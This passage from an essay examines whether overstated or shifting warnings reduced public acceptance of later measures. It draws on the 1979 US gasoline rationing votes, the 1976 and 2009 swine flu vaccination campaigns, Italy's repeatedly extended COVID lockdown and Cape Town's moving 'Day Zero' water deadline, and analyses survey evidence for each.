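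Carter's forecast is hard to judge because the danger may have been overstated, averted, or partly both. Oil was plentiful by the mid-1980s, so people who had accused him of exaggerating could feel vindicated. But he had forecast what would happen without profound changes, and consumption did fall after prices rose steeply in 1979 and 1980.

In 1979, President Carter sent Congress a standby plan for petrol rationing, as a 1975 law required. In his *Standby Gasoline Rationing Plan Statement on Senate Approval of the Plan* (1979), he stressed that the plan was for a future emergency and would not force anyone to save petrol immediately. The Senate approved it by 58 votes to 39, but the House rejected it on 10 May by 246 to 159 (Voteview, *96th Congress > House > Vote 128*, 1979).

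Much of the argument was about who would get the coupons. The original plan gave every vehicle owner the same number. The Senate voted 66 to 30, according to Voteview, for an amendment that tied the number to each state's past gasoline consumption per vehicle. This helped states where people drove long distances at the expense of states where they drove less. Senator Bob Dole of Kansas objected in a press release, *President's Gas Rationing Plan Gives No Assurance for Agricultural Safety, Dole Says* (1979), that farm areas still had no guarantee of enough fuel. Carter had already conceded in his *Standby Gasoline Rationing Plan Message to the Congress* (1979) that no plan could seem fair to everyone.

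Even after the summer's queues, Congress wanted to keep control over rationing. The Michigan Daily's *Rationing bill collapses in House* reported that the House voted 232 to 187 to give Congress two chances to reject any plan. The House also voted 234 to 189 for a version with one chance, according to Voteview. Carter submitted a new plan in June 1980. The Christian Science Monitor's *House committee keeps gasoline-rationing bill alive* explains that he could use it only if the country lost 20 per cent of its oil supplies for at least 30 days. According to Voteview, opponents failed by four votes to bring a motion against it to the House floor. The plan stood, but no president ever used it.

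### Fairness, visible scarcity and suspected motive

The effect of suspicion depended on whom people suspected. The Dorking cleaner who distrusted her grocer had a reason to want rationing and price control, because both would restrict him. Americans who thought oil companies were withholding petrol had a similar reason to prefer rationing to higher prices, which would have rewarded the companies. But critics of bread rationing suspected the government, and more government control would not have eased that suspicion. If most people in a poll doubt a shortage, we therefore still cannot tell whether they will oppose a restriction.

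People were more willing to accept rationing when they could see the scarcity, but seeing it did not make them trust the official explanation. In February 1974, trouble getting petrol was associated with support for rationing, even though about three-quarters of the public thought the shortage was contrived. An empty shelf or a closed petrol station is good evidence of a shortage but poor evidence of its cause. Rationing to prevent a shortage that is only forecast, as with bread in 1946 or Carter's "invisible crisis", depends more on trust.

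Fairness probably did most to help people accept rationing when they could agree on what was fair. A fixed ration of butter looks fair because everyone eats, even if rich people can dine out. A fair petrol ration is harder to set because a farmer and a city clerk need such different amounts. In 1973–74, 90 per cent of Murray and colleagues' respondents wanted extra coupons for people in places with little public transport, and 84 per cent wanted them for people who used their cars for business. Each exemption is reasonable, but together they would leave less petrol for everyone else. Disagreement over fair shares may have done more to defeat the 1979 plan than disbelief in the shortage did, although politicians whose voters thought the shortage was a hoax might also have preferred to argue that the plan was unfair to farmers.

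The four cases chosen here cannot be used to measure how doubt affects acceptance of rationing, because they differ in country, decade, good and whether there was a war on. Any of these differences might explain why British housewives accepted butter rationing and the House of Representatives rejected petrol coupons. The polls also used different questions and different respondents. None of the four restrictions clearly followed a false alarm about the same good, so the cases are evidence about doubt in general rather than about a cry-wolf effect. A better study would survey the same people before and after a forecast failed, to find out whether they believed in the shortage and whether they would accept rationing.

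## Did the swine flu alarms of 1976 and 2009 weaken later public-health measures?

In 1976 the US government set out to vaccinate the whole country against a swine flu pandemic that never came. In 2009 a different swine flu virus did spread around the world, but it was much less serious than governments had expected, and many of them had large stocks of vaccine left over.

Many people thought the 2009 warnings were exaggerated, and in Switzerland trust in health institutions fell over the following year. But it is much harder to show that either episode made people less willing to accept later public-health measures. Both vaccination campaigns were voluntary, so research on them mostly concerns how people respond to advice rather than whether they would accept restrictions.

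### From Fort Dix to a national programme

In January 1976 flu broke out among recruits at Fort Dix, an army training centre in New Jersey. Most of the sick had that winter's ordinary strain, but in February the federal Center for Disease Control (CDC) identified swine flu in four men, one of whom had died. The virus resembled the one that experts blamed for the pandemic of 1918–19, which had killed about half a million Americans, and people under 50 had no antibodies to it. Many specialists also believed that pandemics occurred roughly once a decade, and the last had been in 1968.

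Investigators eventually found 13 recruits who had been ill with swine flu. *The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978), a review the government commissioned afterwards, reports that blood tests suggested as many as 500 had caught it. *The Swine Flu Episode and the Fog of Epidemics*, a memoir by an official who ran one of the federal research institutes, puts the number at about 200 and describes the disease as mild apart from one or two deaths. A single death looked alarming among 13 patients but much less so among several hundred infections. Nobody found the virus spreading between people anywhere else in the world.

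The CDC's advisory committee on vaccination met on 10 March. Most members put the chance of a pandemic somewhere between 2 and 20 per cent, though Edwin Kilbourne, an eminent flu specialist who attended, thought it very likely. They didn't tell one another their figures, which they regarded as personal judgments rather than science. Some may have had separate probabilities in mind for the virus spreading and for its being as deadly as in 1918. If both were 2 per cent, the chance of another 1918 was one in 2,500.

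The probabilities had dropped out of the discussion by the time it reached the White House.

| Date in 1976 | Who | What they said or thought about a pandemic |
|---|---|---|
| 10 March | Most committee members, privately | A chance of 2 to 20 per cent |
| 13 March | David Sencer, director of the CDC, in a memo | "a strong possibility" |
| 15 March | David Mathews, the health secretary, to the budget director | There "will be a major flu epidemic", killing a million Americans |
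| 19 July | Theodore Cooper, the senior health official under Mathews, to President Ford | Possible, with the probability unknown |

Mathews's note clearly overstated the danger, but he sent it to a colleague. The public heard a softer version. When the CDC announced the Fort Dix cases in February, it mentioned the 1918 flu pandemic, and NBC showed old photographs of people in masks.

The people involved still disagreed decades later about who had brought up the 1918 pandemic. Sencer and Millar (2006), two of the officials who ran the programme, defend it in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*. They say that the CDC had deliberately played down the comparison with 1918 and that a member of Mathews's staff raised it. But the second item in Sencer's own memo, under the heading "Facts", was that the virus was related to the one behind the 1918 pandemic, and it gave that pandemic's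 American death toll.

The decision to make vaccine could still have been right even though the danger was overstated. Sencer argued in his memo that the government could tolerate unnecessary spending better than unnecessary deaths, which is in effect the cost-loss rule. He put the cost at $134 million. At a 2 per cent chance of a pandemic, and assuming the vaccine did no harm of its own, that was worth spending if the vaccine would prevent more than $6.7 billion in losses when a pandemic occurred. That figure is plausible for a serious pandemic.

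Making the vaccine and giving it to everybody were separate decisions, however. Russell Alexander, a member of the committee, asked at what point they would stop preparing to vaccinate and stockpile the vaccine instead, but got no answer. Sencer's staff had already rejected stockpiling, because immunity takes two weeks to develop after vaccination and air travellers could carry the virus across the country sooner. Kilbourne (2006), in *Influenza Pandemics of the 20th Century*, still defended immediate vaccination thirty years later. Neustadt and Fineberg thought the committee had missed an opportunity by failing to say what evidence would change the plan.

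In March, Ford had heard no estimate of how likely a pandemic was, and this mattered in July. By then there had been no new cases of swine flu for months, and most specialists thought a pandemic was becoming less likely every week. Ford asked Cooper whether anything had changed since March. Cooper replied, correctly, that a pandemic was still possible and that its probability was unknown, and Ford decided to carry on. Neustadt and Fineberg point out that officials cannot report a fall in a probability they describe as "unknown". If Ford had heard "about 10 per cent" in March, he could have heard a lower number in July.

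### Why the programme stopped

The manufacturers had made the vaccine by then but could not get insurance against claims for side effects, so they would not release it. Congress seemed in no hurry to help. In early August the press began reporting that members of the American Legion, a veterans' organisation, had died of an unknown lung disease after a convention in Philadelphia. For a few days people thought the disease might be swine flu. It was not, but the scare prompted Congress to act, and on 12 August Ford signed a law under which people would bring their claims against the government. Sencer and Millar think that the manufacturers' demand for protection convinced the public that something was wrong with the vaccine. At the end of August, a Gallup poll found that 93 per cent of Americans had heard of the programme and 53 per cent intended to be vaccinated.

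Vaccination began on 1 October. Ten days later, three people over 70 with heart conditions died soon after being vaccinated at the same clinic in Pittsburgh. Nine states suspended the programme, and news agencies started a national count of deaths after vaccination. Laboratory tests cleared the vaccine, Ford and his family had their injections on television, and most of the states resumed. Neustadt and Fineberg thought that officials should have expected such deaths and warned everyone in advance, because some of the millions of elderly people vaccinated would die of something else the next day.

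Doctors then found more cases than expected of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that often paralyses people and occasionally kills them, among those who had been vaccinated. On 16 December the government suspended vaccination, and the mass programme never restarted. Sencer and Millar argue that if swine flu had been spreading, the vaccine's protection would have far outweighed its small risk. They are probably right, so the false alarm and the side effect did their damage together, because people were risking paralysis, however slightly, to protect themselves from a disease that was not spreading.

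The 1976 vaccine could not plausibly have averted the danger, because the virus had already failed to spread for seven months before the first member of the public was vaccinated.

### The legacy of 1976

Neustadt and Fineberg severely criticised how officials had made their decisions. They found that specialists had been overconfident in theories based on little evidence, that health officials had been too eager to make their political superiors do the right thing, and that the government had committed itself in March to more than it needed to decide then. Officials had also paid too little attention to how the programme would work in practice, to the press and to the long-term credibility of their institutions. But Neustadt and Fineberg rejected the popular theory that Ford had backed the programme to win votes.

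Neustadt and Fineberg were much less sure that the public had lost faith in vaccination. The effects on general opinion "seem small", they wrote, and might even be positive, because millions of people had perhaps heard of flu vaccination for the first time. They added that "nobody has good information". A Harvard catalogue entry for their report uses stronger language, mentioning "a progressive loss of credibility for public health authorities". That could well be true of the period when the programme was falling apart, but a catalogue entry isn't evidence that fewer people were vaccinated later.

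The 1976 programme vaccinated more than 40 million people in about ten weeks, twice as many as had ever been vaccinated against flu in one season. This was far fewer than the 53 per cent of people who had said they would have the injection, but the campaign started late, children had to wait for further trials, and it ended early. Vaccination of people at high risk from flu doubled. These figures date from before the public knew how the episode would end, so they don't show how people would have responded to the next warning.

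The clearest damage was among people close to the decision. Doctors in medical schools, journalists, members of Congress and officials in both the Ford and Carter administrations remembered the swine flu programme as a "fiasco" or a "disaster". A year later, some of the officials involved still flushed when they talked about it. In February 1977 Joseph Califano, the new health secretary, dismissed Sencer. But the government did not give up on flu vaccine. Califano let limited vaccination of high-risk people resume because an ordinary strain of flu had broken out in a Miami nursing home, and by 1978 there was the prospect of a permanent programme for high-risk groups, which flu specialists had wanted for years.

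People may have remembered the 1976 vaccine's side effect longer than the false alarm. In 2009, the French media discussed whether the new swine flu vaccine might cause Guillain-Barré syndrome, which American doctors had first associated with flu vaccine in 1976. Someone who refused the 2009 vaccine for this reason had learned something from 1976 about vaccines rather than about the reliability of warnings.

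### The pandemic of 2009

In spring 2009 a new H1N1 virus began spreading in Mexico and the United States. The World Health Organization (WHO) raised its pandemic alert to phase 5 on 29 April and to phase 6, the highest level, on 11 June. By May 2010 the virus had reached more than 200 countries and territories and caused 18,036 recorded deaths (van der Weerd, Timmermans and colleagues, 2011, *Monitoring the level of government trust, risk perception and intention*). The true number was surely higher, since doctors do not test everyone who dies of flu.

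The 2009 alarm was not false, but the warnings may have been overstated. *Pandemic Influenza Planning, United States, 1978–2008* explains that health authorities define a pandemic by how far a disease spreads, not by how many people it kills. The WHO's declaration was correct by that definition, but to anyone who associates the word "pandemic" with 1918, it sounds like a forecast of mass death. Some governments encouraged that interpretation. The Dutch government, for example, began with a worst-case scenario and later said that the virus was mild. Van der Weerd and colleagues suspect that people thought the government was contradicting itself, when it may have been reporting better information.

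The vaccine orders were easy to criticise afterwards. France bought 94 million doses in July 2009, enough for three-quarters of its population to have two each. Only about 10 per cent of people were vaccinated, which even at two doses each would have used roughly one dose in eight. In many countries, much of the vaccine arrived after infections had peaked.

In June 2010 the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe accused the WHO and European health authorities of wasting public money and causing unjustified fear. It also complained that the WHO would not say which experts had advised it or what links they had with drug companies. The WHO's own review committee, chaired by Harvey Fineberg, who had co-written the review of the 1976 programme, replied in 2011. It had found no evidence of malfeasance, but it criticised the WHO for keeping its advisers' names secret during the pandemic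 and for being unclear about whether an outbreak had to be severe to count as a pandemic.

The WHO had set up this committee to judge the WHO's own conduct, so the finding about malfeasance carries less weight than an outside body's would. But the two bodies were partly answering different questions, since governments can waste money and frighten people unnecessarily without anyone being corrupt. The charge about motives was probably more damaging to public trust, because better forecasts would not show that officials had acted honestly.

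### Doubt while the virus was spreading

British opinion is the best documented. Rubin, Finn and colleagues (2015), in *Who is sceptical about emerging public health threats?*, analysed 39 telephone surveys of 42,420 people in the United Kingdom between May 2009 and February 2010. Overall, 55.1 per cent agreed that "too much fuss" was being made about the risk of swine flu. Only about one in ten people the interviewers spoke to completed the survey, so the exact figure is uncertain, but the trend over time is more informative.

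About half the population already held this view when the first survey began on 1 May, two days after the WHO moved to phase 5. Nobody in Britain had died by then, and people could not yet have been reacting to a failed warning about this virus. Agreement dipped when infections peaked in summer and winter, but Rubin and colleagues found it striking how little it changed overall. The government's advertisements and the leaflet it sent to every household made no difference.

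Earlier health scares in Britain, including mad cow disease and bird flu, might explain the early doubt. If people had concluded from these that health warnings are usually exaggerated, their response in May 2009 was a cry-wolf effect. But they may also have been doubtful because they distrusted the media in general, or because they felt healthy and had seen nobody ill. The surveys included no questions about earlier warnings, so they can't distinguish between these explanations.

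The sceptics were more likely to be men, white, over 65 and in professional or managerial households. People who knew someone with swine flu were less likely to be sceptical. Sceptics also tended to say that they knew a lot about the outbreak, although they got fewer of six factual questions right. Rubin and colleagues treat this as false confidence, but judging by the individual questions, sceptics seem to have picked the reassuring answer whether or not it was true. They were more likely to believe, wrongly, that the ordinary flu vaccine would protect them, but also more likely to know that you can't catch swine flu from pork and that it had not yet killed thousands of people.

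Earlier analyses of British surveys, cited by Rubin and colleagues, found that people who thought the danger was exaggerated were less likely to increase their handwashing or to intend to be vaccinated. This correlation, measured at one moment, doesn't show that doubt reduced precaution, because people who didn't want an injection also had a reason to decide that the danger was exaggerated.

In the Netherlands, people took more precautions while their trust in the government fell. Van der Weerd and colleagues analysed 16 telephone surveys of 8,060 people between April and November 2009. Average trust in the government fell from 9.29 to 8.52 on a scale from 0 to 15, and most of the fall came before the first Dutch death in August. In the first weeks, people who distrusted official information most often complained that it was incomplete or that the government was keeping things secret. From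 June onwards, they most often complained that the government was exaggerating.

Over the same months, the share who intended to protect themselves, for example through hygiene or vaccination, nearly doubled from 27.6 to 54.2 per cent. The share willing to be vaccinated rose slightly between summer and autumn, from 39.9 to 43.1 per cent. The most likely reason is that people felt more at risk as infections spread, which could easily outweigh a modest loss of trust.

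Trust was only weakly related to willingness to be vaccinated. In the autumn surveys, each extra point of trust was associated with about 5 per cent higher odds of being willing to have the vaccine. If that relationship is causal, the whole fall in trust since April would have reduced willingness by only about one percentage point. At the start of the pandemic, people who trusted the government more were less likely to plan any precautions, perhaps because they expected the government to deal with it. The surveys measured intentions and each interviewed different people, so it is unknown whether the people who lost trust were the ones who went unvaccinated.

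Refusal was most conspicuous in France. *Low Acceptability of A/H1N1 Pandemic Vaccination in French Adult Population* (Schwarzinger, Flicoteaux and colleagues, 2010) reports an online survey of 2,253 adults under 65 in November 2009, a week before infections peaked. Only 17.0 per cent had been vaccinated or intended to be. *The 2009 pandemic H1N1 influenza vaccination in France* (Raude, Caille-Brillet and Setbon, 2010) reports a figure of 27.4 per cent from a telephone survey of 1,003 people a few weeks later. That survey included people over 65, who were the most willing to be vaccinated, and this accounts for part of the difference.

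The reasons people gave suggest that disregard for an exaggerated warning was not the main explanation for these numbers. Schwarzinger and colleagues' survey let people choose as many reasons as they liked from a list, whereas Raude and colleagues' survey asked an open question, and the researchers then sorted the answers.

| Reason for refusing the vaccine | Online, November (any number of reasons) | Telephone, December (open question) |
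|---|---|---|
| The vaccine is unsafe | 71.2% | 35.2% |
| The flu is not serious, or not a risk to me | 19.7% | 27.9% |
| The vaccine does not work | 17.3% | 11.8% |
| Distrust of the media, companies or authorities | Not listed | 6.1% |

Fear of the vaccine was the most common reason for refusing it in both surveys. The view that the flu was minor is closer to a judgment that the warnings were overstated, but people could form it from the illness they saw around them, and the flu was in fact minor for most people. Few refusers mentioned distrust unprompted, but it may still have contributed, because someone who thinks a vaccine is dangerous disbelieves the officials who say it is safe.

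The French government probably made things worse by leaving family doctors out of the campaign. It set up special vaccination centres instead, mainly because of cost and logistics. In the online survey, 59.5 per cent of people whose own doctor had advised vaccination accepted it, compared with 11.7 per cent of those who had seen a doctor or other health professional and received no such advice. Some of that gap must exist because doctors recommended the vaccine to patients who were at greater risk or seemed willing. Only 8 per cent of respondents had received the advice. The government reversed its policy in January 2010, when the first wave was over.

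### Effects after the pandemic

*Longitudinal Investigation of Public Trust in Institutions* (Bangerter, Krings and colleagues, 2012) comes closer to showing how the same people's opinions change when a forecast fails, which the rationing polls could not show. The Swiss postal survey, which was about bird flu, happened to begin in March 2009, just before swine flu appeared. The researchers questioned the same people again in spring 2010, and 602 answered both times. Three-quarters of these had returned the first questionnaire before the outbreak.

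Trust fell for seven of the eight institutions listed. It fell most for the WHO, the pharmaceutical industry and medical organisations, though medical organisations remained the most trusted. By 2010, 79 per cent thought the media had exaggerated the risk, and 67 per cent thought the government had put too much pressure on people to be vaccinated. In addition, 44 per cent believed the government had played up the crisis to use up its stocks of Tamiflu, an antiviral drug. These three figures may be somewhat too high, because the scale offered three degrees of agreement and only two of disagreement.

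In the second survey, the researchers asked half the sample how much they trusted the institutions to deal with swine flu and the other half about bird flu. The answers hardly differed, so people who had lived through the swine flu pandemic also had less confidence in how the same institutions would handle a different virus. This is the best evidence from either episode that doubt can carry over from one danger to another, although the two diseases are very similar.

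It is less clear that overstated warnings caused the fall. The study had no comparison group that had not experienced the pandemic, so trust might have been falling anyway. Bangerter and colleagues suggest another cause for the sharp drops in trust in the WHO and the drug companies. Early in 2010, just before the second questionnaire went out, the press covered allegations of conflicts of interest between the two. Readers could have lost trust in the WHO's motives even if they thought its forecasts had been reasonable.

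The survey also measured trust but did not observe behavior in a later outbreak. Bangerter and colleagues think the loss of trust could make people less cooperative in one, but they present this as a plausible fear and call for research on it.

Seasonal flu vaccination is a rough way to look for an effect on later measures, because governments make much the same offer every winter. According to official figures, uptake among older people in France fell noticeably in the winter after the 2009 pandemic and kept falling for several years. In England it stayed roughly level. If thinking the warnings were overblown was enough to put people off later vaccines, uptake should have fallen in England too, since more than half of British respondents had said there was too much fuss. The dispute in France had been largely about vaccine safety, and older people who came to doubt a flu vaccine in 2009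 had an obvious reason to refuse the next one. Two countries are too few to settle the question, and they also differ in how doctors deliver vaccines and in how people felt about vaccination before the pandemic.

The evidence linking 2009 to behaviour in the COVID-19 pandemic is weaker still, because none of the surveys described here followed its respondents to 2020. A researcher could compare countries where the 2009 campaign went badly with countries where it went well, but how well it went depended partly on how much people already trusted their governments. In Switzerland, people's trust in medical organisations before the vaccine arrived predicted whether they would get it.

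This earlier distrust is the hardest problem. Conway-Moore, Birch and colleagues (2025), in *How populist-aligned views affect receipt of non-COVID-19-related public health interventions*, reviewed 30 studies from wealthy countries. People who distrusted governments, scientists or other elites were generally less likely to accept vaccines and other preventive care, and there was preliminary evidence that they followed hygiene and distancing advice less in 2009. But 28 of the 30 studies measured attitudes and behaviour at the same time, and Conway-Moore and colleagues consider them limited evidence of cause. A person who has always distrusted the authorities would probably call the 2009 warning hype and also refuse a vaccine in 2021, so the two would be correlated even if the events of 2009 had changed nobody's mind.

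Party loyalty can produce the same pattern. In the election year of 1976, many Americans believed that Ford's vaccination programme was a political manoeuvre, and Sencer and Millar think that his televised vaccination encouraged this suspicion. People who opposed a president had reason to doubt his warning before they knew whether it was right, and to doubt his party's next warning for the same reason.

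Asking people in a later pandemic what they remember of 2009 would not solve this problem, because their views of the later measures could affect their memories. Someone who resented a lockdown in 2020 might remember swine flu as the first time the experts got it wrong, even if they had willingly got vaccinated at the time.

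## What happens when the announced date keeps moving?

On 9 March 2020 the Italian government told the whole country to stay at home until 3 April. On 1 April it extended the lockdown to 13 April, and on 10 April to 3 May. Just over two years earlier, Cape Town had announced the date it would have to turn off most of its residents' taps. It then changed the date at least nine times in under four months, and finally said the taps would stay on.

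Cape Town moved the expected date of a danger, which gave people more reason to doubt the danger itself than Italy did by moving the end date of a restriction. Forecasters who revise their date for some future level of AI capability are in the same position as Cape Town.

### When a lockdown outlasts its end date

Briscese, Lacetera and colleagues (2023), in *Expectations, reference points, and compliance with COVID-19 social distancing measures*, surveyed about 900 Italians at each of three points in the first wave, when cases were rising fast, had levelled off, and were falling. The researchers reminded people of the official end date and asked how long they thought the lockdown would really last. The researchers then described three possible extensions in random order: a few weeks, a few months, or as long as necessary. After each one, they asked whether people would isolate themselves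 more, less or as much as before.

| Survey | Official end date | Expected it to end then | Expected a few more weeks | Expected months more or no fixed end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–20 March | 3 April | 2.8% | 42.7% | 54.5% |
| 8–10 April | 13 April | Very few | 70.9% | About a quarter |
| 22–24 April | 3 May | Nearly 40% | Almost half | A small minority |

Most people said they would carry on as before under any of the extensions. The share who said they would isolate less was 12.4 per cent for an extension of a few weeks and 19.5 per cent for an indefinite one. The length of the extension mattered less than how it compared with what the person had expected. If it was longer than expected, the odds of isolating less rather than carrying on as before were about 50 per cent higher than if it matched expectations, and if it was much longer they were twice as high. An extension shorter than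 expected made little difference. Once the researchers accounted for surprise, people were no more likely to say they would isolate less under a long extension than a short one, and were somewhat more likely to say they would isolate more, perhaps because a long extension suggests a serious epidemic.

Briscese and colleagues think people's expectations acted as reference points. On this theory, people judge an outcome against what they expected, and a disappointment affects them more than a pleasant surprise of the same size. Three more weeks indoors would feel like a loss to someone who expected to go out on Monday, while someone who expected to stay in until July would be relieved. The reaction was strongest among people who had expected the lockdown to end on the official date, whose odds of cutting back were more than two and a half times as high as when an extension matched expectations.

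People could react like this without distrusting the government. Someone can agree that an extension is necessary and still be too disappointed to put up with it. Briscese and colleagues point out that repeated extensions might also suggest that officials don't know what they are doing, but their survey can't separate distrust from disappointment. The difference matters for later restrictions because distrust could easily carry over to a new danger, while disappointment about a lockdown probably fades once the lockdown ends.

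The extensions were hypothetical, and the researchers did not control what people expected. Someone who expects a lockdown to end on time may also think the disease is mild, and would then resent any extension. About a tenth of respondents said they would isolate less under all three extensions, and most of them had expected the lockdown to end on the official date. Some may have decided to stop isolating on that date. The results held when the researchers adjusted for how many precautions people were already taking and, in the first survey, for their fear of catching the virus. That makes this explanation less likely but does not rule it out.

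Phone data support the theory less well than they first appear to. Briscese and colleagues used location records from about 170,000 phone users to estimate how often people came within 50 metres of each other. Contact fell steeply in March, stayed very low after the first extension, and rose after the second. The researchers suggest that the first extension did little harm because nearly everyone expected it, and that people later began to expect an early end. Their own survey fits this explanation badly. Around the time the government announced the second extension, 70.9 per cent of people expected a few more weeks, and they got just under three, so most were not surprised. Warmer weather and falling deaths, which the researchers also mention, explain the increase in contact at least as well.

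### The dispute over pandemic fatigue

People might also follow the rules less closely simply because restrictions last a long time, even if the government never announces an end date. This idea, known as pandemic fatigue, influenced policy in Britain. According to Reicher and Drury (2021), in *Pandemic fatigue?*, it was used in March 2020 to argue for delaying the first restrictions, in October to argue for delaying a short lockdown that the government's scientific advisers wanted, and in December to argue for relaxing the rules over Christmas. If the idea was wrong, the government acted late needlessly because it feared losing the public's cooperation.

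*A worldwide assessment of changes in adherence to COVID-19 protective behaviours* (Petherick, Goldszmidt and colleagues, 2021) found that physical distancing declined during 2020. The British psychologists Reicher and Drury argued that adherence had stayed remarkably high, but they were measuring something different.

| | Petherick and colleagues | Reicher and Drury |
|---|---|---|
| Places | 14 countries (surveys), 124 countries (phone data) | United Kingdom |
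| Behaviour | Avoiding gatherings, staying in, visiting shops, wearing masks | Hygiene, keeping a distance, wearing masks, self-isolating |
| Measure | Average change since the first month, adjusted for how strict the rules were | Share of people following the rules |
| Result | Distancing fell, then partly recovered; mask wearing rose | 90% or more for most rules, about 18% for self-isolation |

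Petherick and colleagues' surveys collected 238,797 responses. Five to six months after the first compulsory measures, people's score for avoiding gatherings had fallen by 0.68 points on a five-point scale. Two months later, it was 0.54 points below its starting level. Phone data showed a similar pattern, as visits to shops and places of recreation, adjusted for the strictness of the rules, rose by 19 percentage points and then fell to about 16 points above the first month's level. Mask wearing rose throughout, and by more than would be expected from the rules alone.

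Someone who goes from always avoiding gatherings to usually avoiding them lowers the average in the international surveys but still counts as following the rules most of the time. An average can also stay high while a minority stops complying altogether. So both sides could be right about the figures. Michie, West and Harvey (2020), in *The concept of “fatigue” in tackling covid-19*, also saw no evidence of declining compliance in Britain by October 2020, though they thought adherence was lower than it needed to be.

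Researchers disagree more about causes. Reicher and Drury blame low rates of self-isolation on practical obstacles. During the first British lockdown, the poorest people were six times more likely than the richest to leave home but just as motivated to stay in. In New York, where the city offered people money, hotel rooms and pet care, as many as 95 per cent isolated. Reicher and Drury's article is a commissioned opinion piece that was not peer reviewed, and both advised the government on behaviour during the pandemic. Still, these comparisons suggest that people can break a rule they support.

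Petherick and colleagues consider fatigue a possible cause among several. It would help explain why people kept up an easy habit like wearing a mask but not a more burdensome one like staying away from friends. But fatigue alone should produce a steady decline rather than a partial recovery. Distancing may also have started unusually high because Europeans had just watched the outbreak in Italy. The decline remained when the researchers adjusted for deaths, internet searches about the virus and temperature, but none of these directly measures how frightened people were.

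They also found that distancing declined about equally in countries with high and low trust in institutions before the pandemic, but declined less where people trusted one another. This is some evidence against the idea that trust in the authorities keeps people compliant during long restrictions, although trust measured years earlier can't show how much damage broken promises did in 2020.

In Britain, public acceptance apparently survived the government imposing, easing and reimposing restrictions several times. When England began its third lockdown in January 2021, polls that Reicher and Drury cite found that 85 per cent of the public endorsed it and 77 per cent thought it should have come sooner. But infections were surging, so the polls don't show how people would have responded to another lockdown if the previous ones had seemed unnecessary.

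### Cape Town's Day Zero

By late 2017 Cape Town had been through three years of severe drought. The city had already restricted water use and asked residents to save, with mixed success. On the advice of a communications consultancy, it adopted the name "Day Zero" for the day it would turn off most taps, according to *Cape Town’s “Day Zero” water crisis* (Warner and Meissner, 2021). It planned to do this when the dams fell to 13.5 per cent of capacity, before they were empty. Vital services and most of the densely populated informal settlements would keep their supply. Other residents would queue at 200 collection points for 25 litres a day.

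Davis (2018), in *#CapeWaterGate*, traces the first official date to 15 November 2017. The city published updates on a weekly dashboard, and the date moved both earlier and later.

| When announced | Day Zero | City's water use (million litres a day) |
|---|---|---|
| 15 November 2017 | 13 May 2018 | – |
| December 2017 | 18 May | 628 |
| 17 January 2018 | 21 April | Over 600 |
| By early February | 12 April, then 16 April | – |
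| About 6 February | 11 May | No significant fall |
| A week later | 4 June | 529 |
| Later in February | 9 July | 523 |
| By 5 March | 15 July | – |
| About 6 March | 27 August | About 520 |
| 7 March | Not in 2018 | About 520 |

Lists from the time differ on the early dates. The World Economic Forum (2018) began its list with 21 April, while Davis mentions a date as early as 18 March.

The first postponement in February was due to farms rather than residents. Calder (2018), in *Cape Town drought*, reported that many farms had reached their limits on water use, which left more for the city. Residents' savings helped to move the date to 4 June, according to Engineering News' *Day Zero pushed back to June as water users cut back*. SAnews (2018), the government news agency, attributed the move to 9 July partly to further savings and partly to a large transfer of water from farmers in the Groenland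 area.

The date moved so far because the city calculated it by projecting the recent fall in dam levels forward. Helen Zille, the provincial premier, wrote in Daily Maverick (2018) that the dams were dropping by 1.4 per cent a week in January and only 0.4 per cent a week by March. Dams ten percentage points above the shut-off level would reach it in about seven weeks at January's rate and 25 weeks at March's. A modest change in water use could therefore move Day Zero by months, even if nobody's view of the drought had changed. Warner and Meissner criticise the city for naming an exact day when the forecast was so uncertain. A range of dates would have moved too, but fewer of the changes would have looked like mistakes.

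Water use fell as Day Zero receded, from over 600 million litres a day in mid-January to about 520 million in early March. If the postponements had made residents complacent, it should have risen. But over the same period the city raised tariffs steeply, lowered the water pressure and limited each person to 50 litres a day, so people had good reasons to save water even if they no longer believed the dates. Residents also never met the city's target of 450 million litres a day, as a farmers' representative pointed out in March.

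The evidence on what happened after the cancellation is also mixed. Warner and Meissner report that many people lost interest, and cite water use of 555 million litres on 30 April, slightly more than in early March. But one day's figure is weak evidence of a trend. The city kept its strictest limits until October, when winter rain had refilled much of its storage, and water use remained far below pre-drought levels. Higher prices could explain much of that reduction, so it is not strong evidence that people still trusted the city.

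### Claims that the threat was invented

Some residents called Day Zero a fraud before the city cancelled it. IOL's *Day Zero a big con, says activist group* (2018) reports that on 18 February a group in the Tafelsig area described it as a lie to make people buy bottled water and accept costly meters. While the date stood at 9 July, a member of the Cape Town Water Crisis Coalition told the Mail & Guardian (2018) that the Democratic Alliance, the party that ran the city, had "cooked up" Day Zero. The city had already postponed the date several times, which may have prompted these accusations, but the activists had other grievances too. Many poor residents already lived with the threatened emergency, queuing at standpipes every day.

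After the cancellation, a member of the national parliament suggested that the city had invented Day Zero to justify a contract with the Israeli government. An African National Congress (ANC) politician in the provincial legislature accused the Democratic Alliance of fabricating the crisis for kickbacks from a "Jewish mafia". GroundUp's *Stop the drought conspiracy theories* condemned her remarks as antisemitic and the theory as absurd. The ANC governed the country and was the Democratic Alliance's main rival, so party loyalty may explain some of the disbelief, as it may have with Ford's vaccination programme in 1976. But the ANC's national leaders accepted that the drought was serious, and the national government declared it a disaster.

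Janse Rabie of AgriSA, a farmers' organisation, used the phrase "cried wolf" even though he thought the danger was still real. He said that the drought was continuing, the city's new water sources were not yet running and nobody could promise rain. In his view, the city had announced disaster too soon and then retreated too soon. Christine Colvin of the conservation group WWF also said that Day Zero was as likely as it had been a week earlier. People who accuse someone of crying wolf may therefore want more caution next time.

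The city had given suspicious residents some reasons for their suspicion. A former leader of the Democratic Alliance ran the consultancy, and the city's communications director confirmed that the consultancy had proposed the name to get people to use less water. In August 2017 the mayor had also promised that water charges would not rise before the end of June 2018, but the city had introduced steep new tariffs by February. Residents could resent that broken promise even if they had no opinion about the dams.

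Warner and Meissner ask whether Day Zero was a "manufactured" crisis in the political scientist Murray Edelman's sense, meaning one that people create by how they talk about a threat, whether or not the threat is real. The city's presentation of the drought was clearly manufactured in this sense, although the dams really were low.

### Whether residents averted Day Zero

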